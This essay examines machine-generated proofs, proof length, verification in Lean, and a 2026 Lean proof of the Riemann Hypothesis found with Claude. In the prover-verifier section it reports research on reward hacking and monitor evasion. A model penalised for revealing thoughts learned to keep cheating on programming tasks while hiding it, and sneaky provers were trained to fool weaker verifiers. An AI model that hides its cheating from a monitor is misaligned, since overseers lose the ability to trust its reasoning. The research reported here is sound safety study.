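The method applies to much more than graphs. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's results, showed that a verifier with modest computing power can check the answer to any question that a computer could settle using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This holds even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. One such question is which player would win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a very large board, if both played perfectly. A machine that worked out the answer could convince people that it was right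 even if they couldn't follow the play. But the question has to be precise, and somebody still has to find a prover that can answer it.

### Theorems whose proofs are enormously long

In 1936 Gödel announced that the length of a proof can depend dramatically on the system in which it is written. Let S be a system such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, and let T be a suitable stronger system. Write |A|ₛ for the number of symbols in the shortest proof of a theorem A in S, and |A|ₜ for the same number in T. Then for every computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a theorem A with

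|A|ₛ > f(|A|ₜ).

This is the speed-up theorem. One can see how it works from a sentence G that states:

G has no proof in S of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

Gödel had shown how to write such self-referring sentences in the language of arithmetic. If G had a proof that short, a calculation in S would verify it, and S would therefore also prove that G has a short proof. That contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. If S is consistent, then G has no proof that short, and G is true.

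S can also prove G, because there are only finitely many strings of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and S can show that each one is not a proof of G. But since G is true, any proof of it in S must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

If we add the axiom that S is consistent, the argument that G is true becomes a proof in the stronger system. This proof would be of manageable length even when written out formally, and replacing 10¹⁰⁰ with a far larger number would hardly lengthen it.

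George Boolos gave a less self-referential example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It uses a fast-growing function, similar to Ackermann's, whose value for the inputs 5 and 5 is too large for anyone to write out. Suppose that 1 has some property, and that whenever a number has the property, so does the next number. Then the value of Boolos's function for 5 and 5 has it too. In first-order logic, which can make general statements about numbers but not about their properties, the number of symbols in the shortest proof of this is larger than an exponential tower of 65,536 twos. Boolos's proof in second-order logic, which can also generalise about properties, takes about a page.

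So if a machine's proof is too long for anyone to read, the theorem may still have a short proof in a richer system, and people may be able to understand that one. Often a good definition or an intermediate theorem can shorten a proof without new axioms. The long proof of G only eliminates possibilities, like the forty checks of Euler's formula, while the short one shows why G is true.

However, no system makes every proof short. The stronger system has its own version of G, and people can shorten the proof of that statement only by accepting another axiom. Nor can any computer calculate, from the length of a theorem's statement, a limit on how long its shortest proof may be. If one could, it could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do this.

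Some theorems will therefore stay out of practical reach whatever system people adopt. Humans can still form every concept involved, since anyone can understand what G means and what a proof of it would involve. Gödel and Boolos designed their examples to have long proofs, so the examples don't show that the theorems mathematicians care about also have proofs this long.

### The dispute about the four-colour theorem

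In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem using more than a thousand hours of computer time. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. They then used a program to show that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map, a check that nobody could repeat by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that accepting Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem meant changing what mathematicians count as a proof. He thought that proofs are convincing, can be written in a formal system, and can be surveyed, meaning that a mathematician can check the whole argument. Nobody had surveyed Appel and Haken's proof. People believed it partly because they trusted that the computer had worked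 correctly, which is an empirical matter, like the reliability of a telescope.

Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. Simon proves many important theorems in the usual way but later starts to justify some results with the words "Simon says", and the other Martians accept them. Tymoczko argued that an appeal to a computer has the same form. It is more respectable because we know how computers work, and he thought that this knowledge comes from experience.

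Paul Teller (1980) replied that being able to survey a proof helps people check it but is not part of what makes it a proof. This seems right, because a proof remains valid even after everyone who could follow it has died. Tymoczko's claim that belief in the theorem rests partly on experience is harder to answer, though it also applies to long proofs by people. Someone who accepts a theorem because dozens of specialists each checked a part is relying partly on her experience of how trustworthy such specialists are.

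Tyler Burge argued in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998) that people can get a priori knowledge from a computer's proof. Knowledge is a priori if its justification doesn't depend on sense experience, which is how philosophers have traditionally described mathematics. People need their eyes to read the computer's output, just as they do to read a textbook, but Burge holds that seeing the text only gives them access to the argument and isn't part of the justification. In earlier work on testimony, he had argued that a person may accept an intelligible statement that is presented as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. She doesn't first have to collect evidence that the source is reliable.

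This principle does little to justify trusting language models, because people do have stronger reasons not to trust them. Models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and they often fail to detect their own mistakes.

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey agree with Burge about Appel and Haken, because that program automated steps a human mathematician would recognise as reasoning. A language model doesn't clearly do so, and nobody can tell from its internal workings whether it has reasoned well. But Duede and Davey think that if the model's output passes a checker that automates how people check proofs, the result can be a priori knowledge, even if no human could survey the proof.

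Their account fits Lean well. The July bug is a difficulty for it, because people now need to know which version of the kernel somebody used, and they can only learn that from experience. Duede and Davey could answer that a bug report removes a justification, but the absence of a bug report is not part of the justification. A mathematician who learns that she had a fever when she checked a proof should check it again, but she doesn't need to have taken her temperature to be justified in believing her other theorems. Whether or not this answer succeeds, a user of Lean may know that a theorem is true without understanding why.

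### Opaque processes

In a 2009 paper on computer simulation, Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

A computation can be opaque to one person and not to another, or opaque only until somebody studies it. A very long calculation can be essentially opaque even if each step is trivial, because human slowness seems to count as part of human nature. Essential opacity therefore doesn't imply cognitive closure, which requires a concept that people can't form.

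The kernel and a language model are both opaque in this way, but for different reasons. No user follows every step when the kernel checks 13 million lines, but a user could pick any step and see which rule permits it. Checking a sample of steps gives some evidence about the theorem. When a language model writes a proof, a user could pick any multiplication in the model's computation and confirm that the product is right, but this would only be evidence that the computer was running properly, not that the proof was good.

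### Thurston on what proofs are for

In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, and that concentrating on certainty misses this purpose. He believed the four-colour theorem was controversial because people wanted to understand why it was true, and the computer's part of the proof didn't help them. In his view, doubts about whether the theorem was true had little to do with the controversy.

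Thurston's evidence came partly from his own career. As a young man he proved striking theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. He published the proofs in the usual form, and within a few years most other mathematicians had left the field. Thurston thought he had given them finished theorems when they wanted the way of thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his ideas, and the field grew. If correct proofs from a sympathetic human could drive mathematicians out of a field, an agent that publishes thousands of them could do so on a larger scale.

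Still, people have good uses for truths they don't understand. Mathematicians often prove that a result holds if some conjecture is true. A proof of the conjecture then establishes all the results that depend on it, even if nobody can follow the proof. This is compatible with Thurston's claim, which is about what mathematicians are ultimately trying to achieve. But his claim implies that a verified proof nobody understands leaves much of their work undone.

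Checking a proof can sometimes produce understanding. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked people who formalize mathematics to check one of his own proofs because, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the subject well enough to confirm it. After half a year they had checked the central part in Lean. Scholze reported in 2021 that he had learned from the work what makes the argument succeed, which he hadn't really understood when he wrote it. The volunteers had to take the proof apart by hand, and he answered their questions. When an agent writes the Lean version by itself, nobody has to learn anything this way.

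Computational Complexity observes that mathematicians now also use Lean as a timestamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form people can follow. Thurston's view gives them a reason to write the explanation afterwards, but they have less need to if others already accept the theorem.

### Training models to write solutions that others can check

Most of what language models write is not formal proof, so researchers have also tried to train models to make ordinary solutions easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a prover-verifier game, an idea that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct.

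The researchers rewarded the prover for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solutions, with the correct answers available, and repeated the process. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier to check for both the verifier and people with limited time.

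A prover trained only to get the right answer became the most accurate, but its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as judging those of a less heavily trained model. A prover trained to produce checkable solutions gained only about half as much accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax.

The experiment used easy problems with known answers, which were needed to train the verifier. It also measured whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones, which is closer to verification than to understanding. Asking readers to solve new problems after reading the solution would test understanding directly.

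*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Goldwasser and three co-authors, 2024) trained a small model to prove to a fixed verifier that its answers were correct. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 1071 and 462 it is 21, and a model can prove this by also supplying the numbers −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both 1071 and 462, and that −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. This proves that the answer is correct, but it doesn't show how the model found −3 and 7.

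In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used a related method for harder mathematics. For DeepSeekMath-V2, it trained one model to find faults in written proofs and used that model's scores to train another to write them. It also added a check on whether the faults were real. This method rewards the argument as well as the final answer. However, the model that finds faults doesn't have to be weaker than the one that writes the proofs, so people may not find the proofs any easier to follow.

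Rewarding a model for satisfying a weaker checker can also teach it to hide its faults. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a weaker model could often catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. When they penalised the stronger model for thoughts that revealed cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. The sneaky prover in the 2024 game is meant to prevent this by training the verifier on deceptive solutions, but it only helps against tricks the sneaky prover has found.

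*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only to solve problems, and a translator learns to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker verifier can check, without changing the answers. The rewritten argument may have little to do with how the solver reached its answer. This is harmless if people only want to know why a theorem is true, since any sound explanation will do, but the argument would mislead anyone who read it as a record of the solver's reasoning.

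## The AI proofs of 2026 and how people are coming to understand them

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He was one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had vouched for Claude's August result on the zeta function. The release contained about 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. Lean's developers and users confirmed the proof the next day. At that point almost nobody could say how it worked, and Alpöge himself had not mastered all of it. Over the following two weeks, people and AI systems shortened the proof and wrote several explanations of it, but nobody can yet learn the whole argument in a reasonable time.

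### What the Riemann Hypothesis claims

For any number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the endless sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The zeta function can be extended smoothly to all complex numbers except 1 in exactly one way. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) explains that the extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on (the trivial zeros) and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part ½, which puts them on one vertical line.

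The zeros matter because they determine how accurately a standard formula predicts the number of primes. For the first trillion whole numbers, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes, and Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the error as 38,262. Riemann found that each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the number of primes up to x. The wave's height grows roughly like x to the power of the zero's real part, so even one zero with real part 0.9 would make the formula much less accurate for large x. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any x above 2,657 is less than √x × log x/(8π), which is about 1.1 million at a trillion.

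According to Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026), computers have checked the first 12 trillion zeros and found them all on the line. That doesn't prove the hypothesis, just as forty primes in a row didn't prove that Euler's formula always gives a prime.

Mathematicians often study the zeros indirectly, through a sum. Each whole number is assigned 0 if the square of a prime divides it. Otherwise, it is assigned 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The values for the first ten numbers are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to −1. The Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when the size of the sum up to x grows no faster than x^(½ + ε) for every positive ε, which is roughly how fast the gap between heads and tails grows in a series of x coin tosses.

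Dividing each value by nˢ and adding up the results gives 1/ζ(s). That function becomes infinite wherever zeta is zero, so zeta has no zeros in any region where the sum converges. Several of this year's arguments similarly turn a claim about zeros into a claim about the growth of a sum.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces long passages of the four-page statement that Alpöge published with the files. Alpöge writes that he started from two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy" setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. He says Claude made most of the progress from there and "far outpaced" him near the end. A timeline that Claude compiled runs from 6 October to 16 November, when the final entry is "GRH", for the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

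The proof depends on a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and press reports differ on who deserves credit for it. Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the chain, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says Alpöge found it and Claude worked out how long it had to be. The statement says the ideas from the toy setting "led us" to consider such chains, and credits Claude with the length.

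Alpöge says in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he had not mastered higher-rank automorphic forms, which are central to the proof. He said he intended to learn the argument and write it up properly.

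The account of how the work was divided relies on Alpöge's word, and he works for a company whose shares had started trading the day before. He called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it would be false. People can check the theorem without relying on his account.

Alpöge also caused some confusion about the proof's length by writing in another footnote that he had "amused" himself by producing a written version and had "hit 250,000+ pages". Many newspapers reported this number as fact. On 23 November, according to Techno-Science (2026), he said that it had been a joke and apologised. The Lean files are real, but nobody knows how many pages an ordinary written version would need.

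### How other people checked the proof

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a statement endorsed by two organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib. People still had to confirm that the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis. This was fairly easy because Alpöge had used Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, which specialists had reviewed long before there was a proof to check. Mint adds that the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

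Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. He compiled all 175,187 files without an error and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the independent kernel nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and a newer checker, con-leche, in just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, at first reached its limit on computing steps in five files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised it. He also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, a sensible way to look for a mistake in the definition.

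The proof covers both the zeta function and the Dirichlet L-functions, close relatives of zeta that describe how primes are spread over sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where each number is 4 more than the last. It does not cover every function for which mathematicians expect a similar result.

Some of them started using the theorem at once. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) cites the Lean proof and Sutherland's verification files, which its bibliography dates to 22 November, two days after the release.

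The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require that a proof be published in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. Acceptance by proof-checking programs doesn't shorten the wait, so the institute can't award the prize before the end of 2028.

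On the same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a second claimed proof, a 940-page manuscript on the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Vakil says that Masullo wrote it without AI and that the number theorist Brian Conrad had spent months examining it. Many specialists are withholding judgement, because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed, and thezvi reports that Masullo himself considers the manuscript far from ready. Specialists can read his argument but don't know whether it is correct, which is nearly the opposite of their problem with Claude's proof, which they know is correct but can hardly read.

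### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff, again working with Claude, released two shorter Lean versions that prove the same main theorems. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, announced the next day that his checks of the 76,000-line version had found no errors. Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

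Root.cz calculates that the compact version cut the proof by 99.6 per cent. The exact percentage is unreliable, because the smaller count leaves out comments and blank lines while the larger one probably includes everything in the files, but the reduction is enormous either way. Alpöge had admitted that the original contained a lot of unnecessary material, and Lean made it safe to remove because the team could rerun the checkers after each change.

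Somebody who reads one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 48,000 hours, or 24 working years, to read the original. The compact version would take her about 210 hours, a little over five weeks of full-time work.

Neither figure measures how hard the proof is to understand. Most of the 24 years would be spent on material that the proof turned out not to need. Five weeks could be too short, because a single line may refer to a theory that takes a year to learn. At the same speed, the readable version would take about 830 hours, four times as long as the compact one, although it is meant to be easier to follow. A reader could also confirm that every line follows from earlier ones without seeing why the theorem is true, like someone who does all 480 divisions for Euler's formula.

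### The idea of the proof

Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, about a theorem that is a simpler relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. The theorem concerns equations whose two sides need only leave the same remainder after division by a prime p. For the equation y² = x³ − x with p = 13, there are 13 possible values of x, and on average about one value of y fits each, so one would expect about 13 solutions. There are 7. By the theorem, the number of solutions to this equation differs from p by at most 2√p, or about 7.2 when p is 13. As in the Riemann Hypothesis, the error is at most about the size of a square root.

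Stepanov's method is to construct a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution. For example, (x − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting each as many times as its multiplicity, so if every solution has multiplicity m, there are at most d/m solutions. This limit is good if m can be made large without making d much larger. To confirm the multiplicity, one checks that the polynomial's repeated derivatives are also zero at the solutions.

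That last step has no direct counterpart for whole numbers, because there is no known way to differentiate a number such as 15. Alpöge and Claude therefore needed a substitute for multiplicity. According to Root.cz, which summarises Rubinstein's outline of the proof in 15 steps, one central idea is to construct objects that are divisible to a very high degree and compare that divisibility with a limit on their size.

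A much older argument by Pafnuty Chebyshev uses the same tension. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20. This number is a multiple of every prime between 10 and 20, and therefore of their product, 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 = 46,189. It is also less than 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, so the product of the primes must be too. The same reasoning limits the product of the primes between n and 2n for any n. Chebyshev's number has each of these primes as a factor only once. If a number of about the same size had each prime as a factor m times, the limit on the sum of the primes' logarithms would be m times stricter.

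Chebyshev's argument is only an analogy, because the new proof works with automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions, rather than single whole numbers. One of the simplest examples is closely related to the theta function 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, whose exponents are the square numbers. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn an automorphic form with one kind of symmetry into one with another kind. Alpöge describes each lift in the chain as imitating multiplicity.

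Claude proposed that for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, the chain should contain √X lifts, which means a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and then asked what else it could have been. His question also makes sense, because in a standard version of Stepanov's argument, for a number system with q elements, the multiplicity is about √q.

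Rubinstein's outline also connects the primes with elliptic curves that have complex multiplication. One example is y² = x³ − x, which has more symmetry than most elliptic curves. If a pair (x, y) satisfies this equation, so does (−x, iy), where i² = −1.

Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, explained another part of the argument in a six-page note on 2 December. According to MeteoWeb, whose article also repeats the 250,000 pages as fact, the note replaces the question about zeros with an inequality about a weighted sum over primes that remain prime in certain larger number systems. (When one adds i to the whole numbers, for instance, 7 remains prime but 5 does not.) If a certain average of the sum's values at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on) grows no faster than T^(2 + ε) for every positive ε, the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Presumably T is the largest number whose fourth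 power enters the average. In that case T² is the square root of T⁴, so the exponent ½ appears again.

Holtz proves that this inequality implies the hypothesis. A zero off the critical line would make the sum oscillate so strongly that the average would eventually rise above the limit. But she doesn't prove that the average stays below the limit, which is the hardest part and uses the chain of theta lifts. A reader of the note can understand why the implication holds, but has to rely on the Lean proof for the inequality itself.

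### How complete the explanations are

By early December there were several longer accounts, and all of those below had help from AI.

| Account | Length | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's guide, version of 22 November | 265 pages | A central step depends on 13 hypotheses that the guide does not prove |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | A full independent review by people |
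| Bartosz Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages | A full independent review by people |
| Holtz's note | 6 pages | A proof of the central inequality |

A team at the University of Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević says it was the first to turn the whole proof into readable text. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Slijepčević says at least ten outlines of the basic ideas appeared within a day of the release, but they covered only 15 to 20 per cent of the proof. The main technical idea, the exact construction of what he calls the theta tower, was hidden deep in the proof. Several dozen AI agents worked on it for four days, and mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost.

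According to Slijepčević, the work also showed that key steps depend on results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić. The Lean code mentions neither of them, much as Claude's August paper at first left out an earlier result.

Slijepčević thinks a professional mathematician could now read and check everything, but that it would probably take several years. That is a much better estimate of the difficulty than 210 hours, though it is one person's guess and his team has an interest in the value of its own version. He also says mathematicians already understand the key elements well. Both claims can be true, because someone can understand how the main parts of a long argument fit together without having checked each part.

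Specialists' comments suggest that the proof is out of reach in practice but not in principle. Terence Tao says that it seems to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures that connect distant parts of mathematics. Filippo Nuccio commented that it seems to contain practically all the number theory of the past 50 years. People created those theories, so the proof is difficult mostly because it uses so many of them at once. The theta tower is new, but nobody has reported that it requires a concept that number theorists cannot form.

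There are also attempts to apply the method to new cases, which is one of the usual signs of understanding. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. An outside check confirmed that the Lean code compiles, but the code uses three extra axioms, each meant to state a theorem from the literature. Somebody still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems. Such an extension is also weaker evidence of human understanding than it once would have been, because an AI system may be able to adapt an argument before anyone understands it.

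### OpenAI's results in September and October

The Riemann proof followed several other AI results. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move, and a famous problem is whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. In September Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Alpöge had found such a breakdown in the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. OpenAI announced one for the Navier–Stokes equations at almost the same time. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) notes that both results allow an outside force to act on the fluid. The announcements led to a bitter dispute about credit. On the day of the Riemann release, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which Understanding AI says would have been huge news on any other day.

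On 6 October OpenAI published a large collection of mathematics from an unreleased model. Reports of its size differ because they count different things. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each consisting of a main result, its consequences and sometimes a second proof. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, gives 719 manuscripts after three withdrawals. Superinteressante counts 377 results and Understanding AI counts 706. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so it published about one family for every eleven problems.

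The results ranged from matrix multiplication to the Hodge conjecture in algebraic geometry. Some had no Lean version, and OpenAI warned that these could contain problems. An independent advisory group on mathematics and AI said that the publication was only the beginning of the process of human understanding.

The best-known result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that no zero of the zeta function has real part 1, but the region beside that line that they could prove free of zeros became thinner with height. OpenAI's main manuscript shows that no zero at any height has real part greater than 7/8. By symmetry, none has real part between 0 and 1/8 either. A second manuscript proves a weaker bound of 11/12 by another method.

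A bound of 7/8 is much weaker than the full hypothesis, which gives ½. There are roughly 4 × 10⁹⁹⁶ primes below 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Leaving aside much smaller factors, the 7/8 bound limits the error in the standard estimate of that number to about 10⁸⁷⁵, and the full hypothesis limits it to about 10⁵⁰⁰. Still, no fixed bound below 1 had been proved before. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, said that in a sense most of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the 7/8 bound. Jonathan Keating said in the Hindustan Times article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see that bound proved in his lifetime, but he called the November result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

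People understood the quasi-Riemann proof much sooner. On 19 October, less than two weeks after its release, Quanta Magazine reported that specialists generally agreed it was correct. Radziwiłł complained that OpenAI's papers were horribly written and that any journal would reject them at once. Yet within a few weeks he had reportedly reduced the 49-page paper's argument to half a page.

The half page, like the hints in Gowers's measure of difficulty, is presumably for readers who know the field as well as he does. Radziwiłł was also unusually well prepared. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that techniques he and Alexander Dunn had developed earlier contributed to the result, and that people had edited the manuscript with the 11/12 bound to make it more readable. The November proof came without a paper and relied on a much wider range of theories, so no single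 specialist was as well placed to understand it.

Later work shows more directly what mathematicians can do with the October proof. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) isolates one step from OpenAI's work. The step compares two estimates of an average, and if both are accurate enough, 1/ζ(s) must stay finite beyond a fixed boundary, so there are no zeros there. The paper then applies this step to four different averages to improve the bounds. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) carries out a proof with the fractions and the number i, although its estimates reach only 599/600. Isolating a reusable step and knowing what must change in a new case are signs of understanding that nobody has yet shown to the same degree for the November proof.

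### What mathematicians find missing

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in 2026, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages. Somebody has to find a proof, verify it and explain it, and then other mathematicians have to digest it and make it part of theory and teaching. He thinks that AI and Lean speed up finding and verifying proofs but cannot do the rest by themselves. He has also written that a machine-made proof can pass every check and still lack the "penumbra" of insight that normally comes with human work. A person who spends years on a problem learns which approaches fail and why, and which steps in the final proof are important. Some of that knowledge gets into her paper even if she never states it.

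AI agents make failed attempts too, as Claude did with its 650 ideas in the summer. The record of those attempts might contain some of the penumbra, which the 17 million lines of finished proof lack.

Mathematicians have begun to use AI to recover some of what is missing. Instead of reading AI-written papers directly, Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales first asks a model to explain the new ideas and the general picture. He then tries to fill in the details himself, which shows him whether he understood the explanation. Tao similarly used a chatbot to study a counterexample that Alpöge and Claude had found in July to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about polynomials.

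Some mathematicians think the focus on solving problems has become harmful. In a lecture on 9 October, reported in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimising for it blindly now damages mathematics. Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* reports Tao's worry that young mathematicians may lose years of work when a company releases hundreds of results at once. They are also the ones who would normally have time to study such results closely, so losing them would slow the understanding of proofs as well as the search for them.

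Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that even people who only want to know what is true need understanding to get useful answers, because without it they don't know which questions to ask. This is a good reason not to leave all explanations to machines, but it doesn't mean that every answer needs an explanation. Mathematicians who had proved theorems assuming the Riemann Hypothesis, for example, had asked a clear question, and the Lean proof answered it.

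Nearly all mathematicians already believed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so the answer was less interesting than how it might be proved. Tao said in March that mathematicians valued such problems partly because they expected a solution to require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that had seemed separate. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten told Scientific American that a proof could be "something like a Rosetta Stone" for different branches of mathematics, if it was correct and people understood it.

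*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the September results "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The paper asks whether AI is about to solve mathematics the way many people say it has solved chess. A chess program has done its job once it wins, but mathematicians usually keep looking for better proofs of theorems that have already been proved.

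Slijepčević says mathematicians agree that Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is not a "Proof from the Book", their name for an argument so elegant that it shows the real reason why something is true. He believes that such a proof exists. Several elegant partial proofs each have a gap, and he hopes to fill one of the gaps with an idea from somewhere deep in Claude's proof.

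## What people have learned from machine discoveries in games and science

Slijepčević can search Claude's proof for ideas because Claude wrote out every step. A chess program leaves only its moves and the numbers inside its network, so people who want to learn from it have to work out for themselves what it has learned. Researchers have tried this with four of the best chess players in the world.

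### Looking for concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the system still developed internal counterparts of many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The scores below come from their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

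When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its neural network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a set of weights, one for each number, that gives a high weighted sum when the concept is present. If a layer produced only three numbers and the weights were 0, 2 and 1, a position with the numbers 5, 1 and 3 would score 0 × 5 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. The main layer they studied produces 16,384 numbers.

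Nobody can label examples of a concept that nobody knows, so the researchers used AlphaZero's own preferences. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations and chooses one. They compared the chosen line with worse lines it had explored, and assumed that some concept accounted for the difference. A computer then looked for the weights v that

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

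z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of a worse one. The chosen line must therefore score at least as high at every step. If AlphaZero is trying to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, which removes whatever has little to do with the choice. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the conditions, so the computation must exclude that solution.

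Schut and colleagues first tested the approach on concepts that people had already named. When they strengthened the direction inside the network for a known theme, AlphaZero found more of the correct moves in puzzles on that theme. So the network was using the direction to choose moves, at least in those cases.

They then filtered the unknown concepts in two ways. To see whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To see whether a concept was new, they tried to reconstruct its direction from patterns in 17,184 positions from human games, and again from the same number of AlphaZero's. They kept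 the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of those left. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

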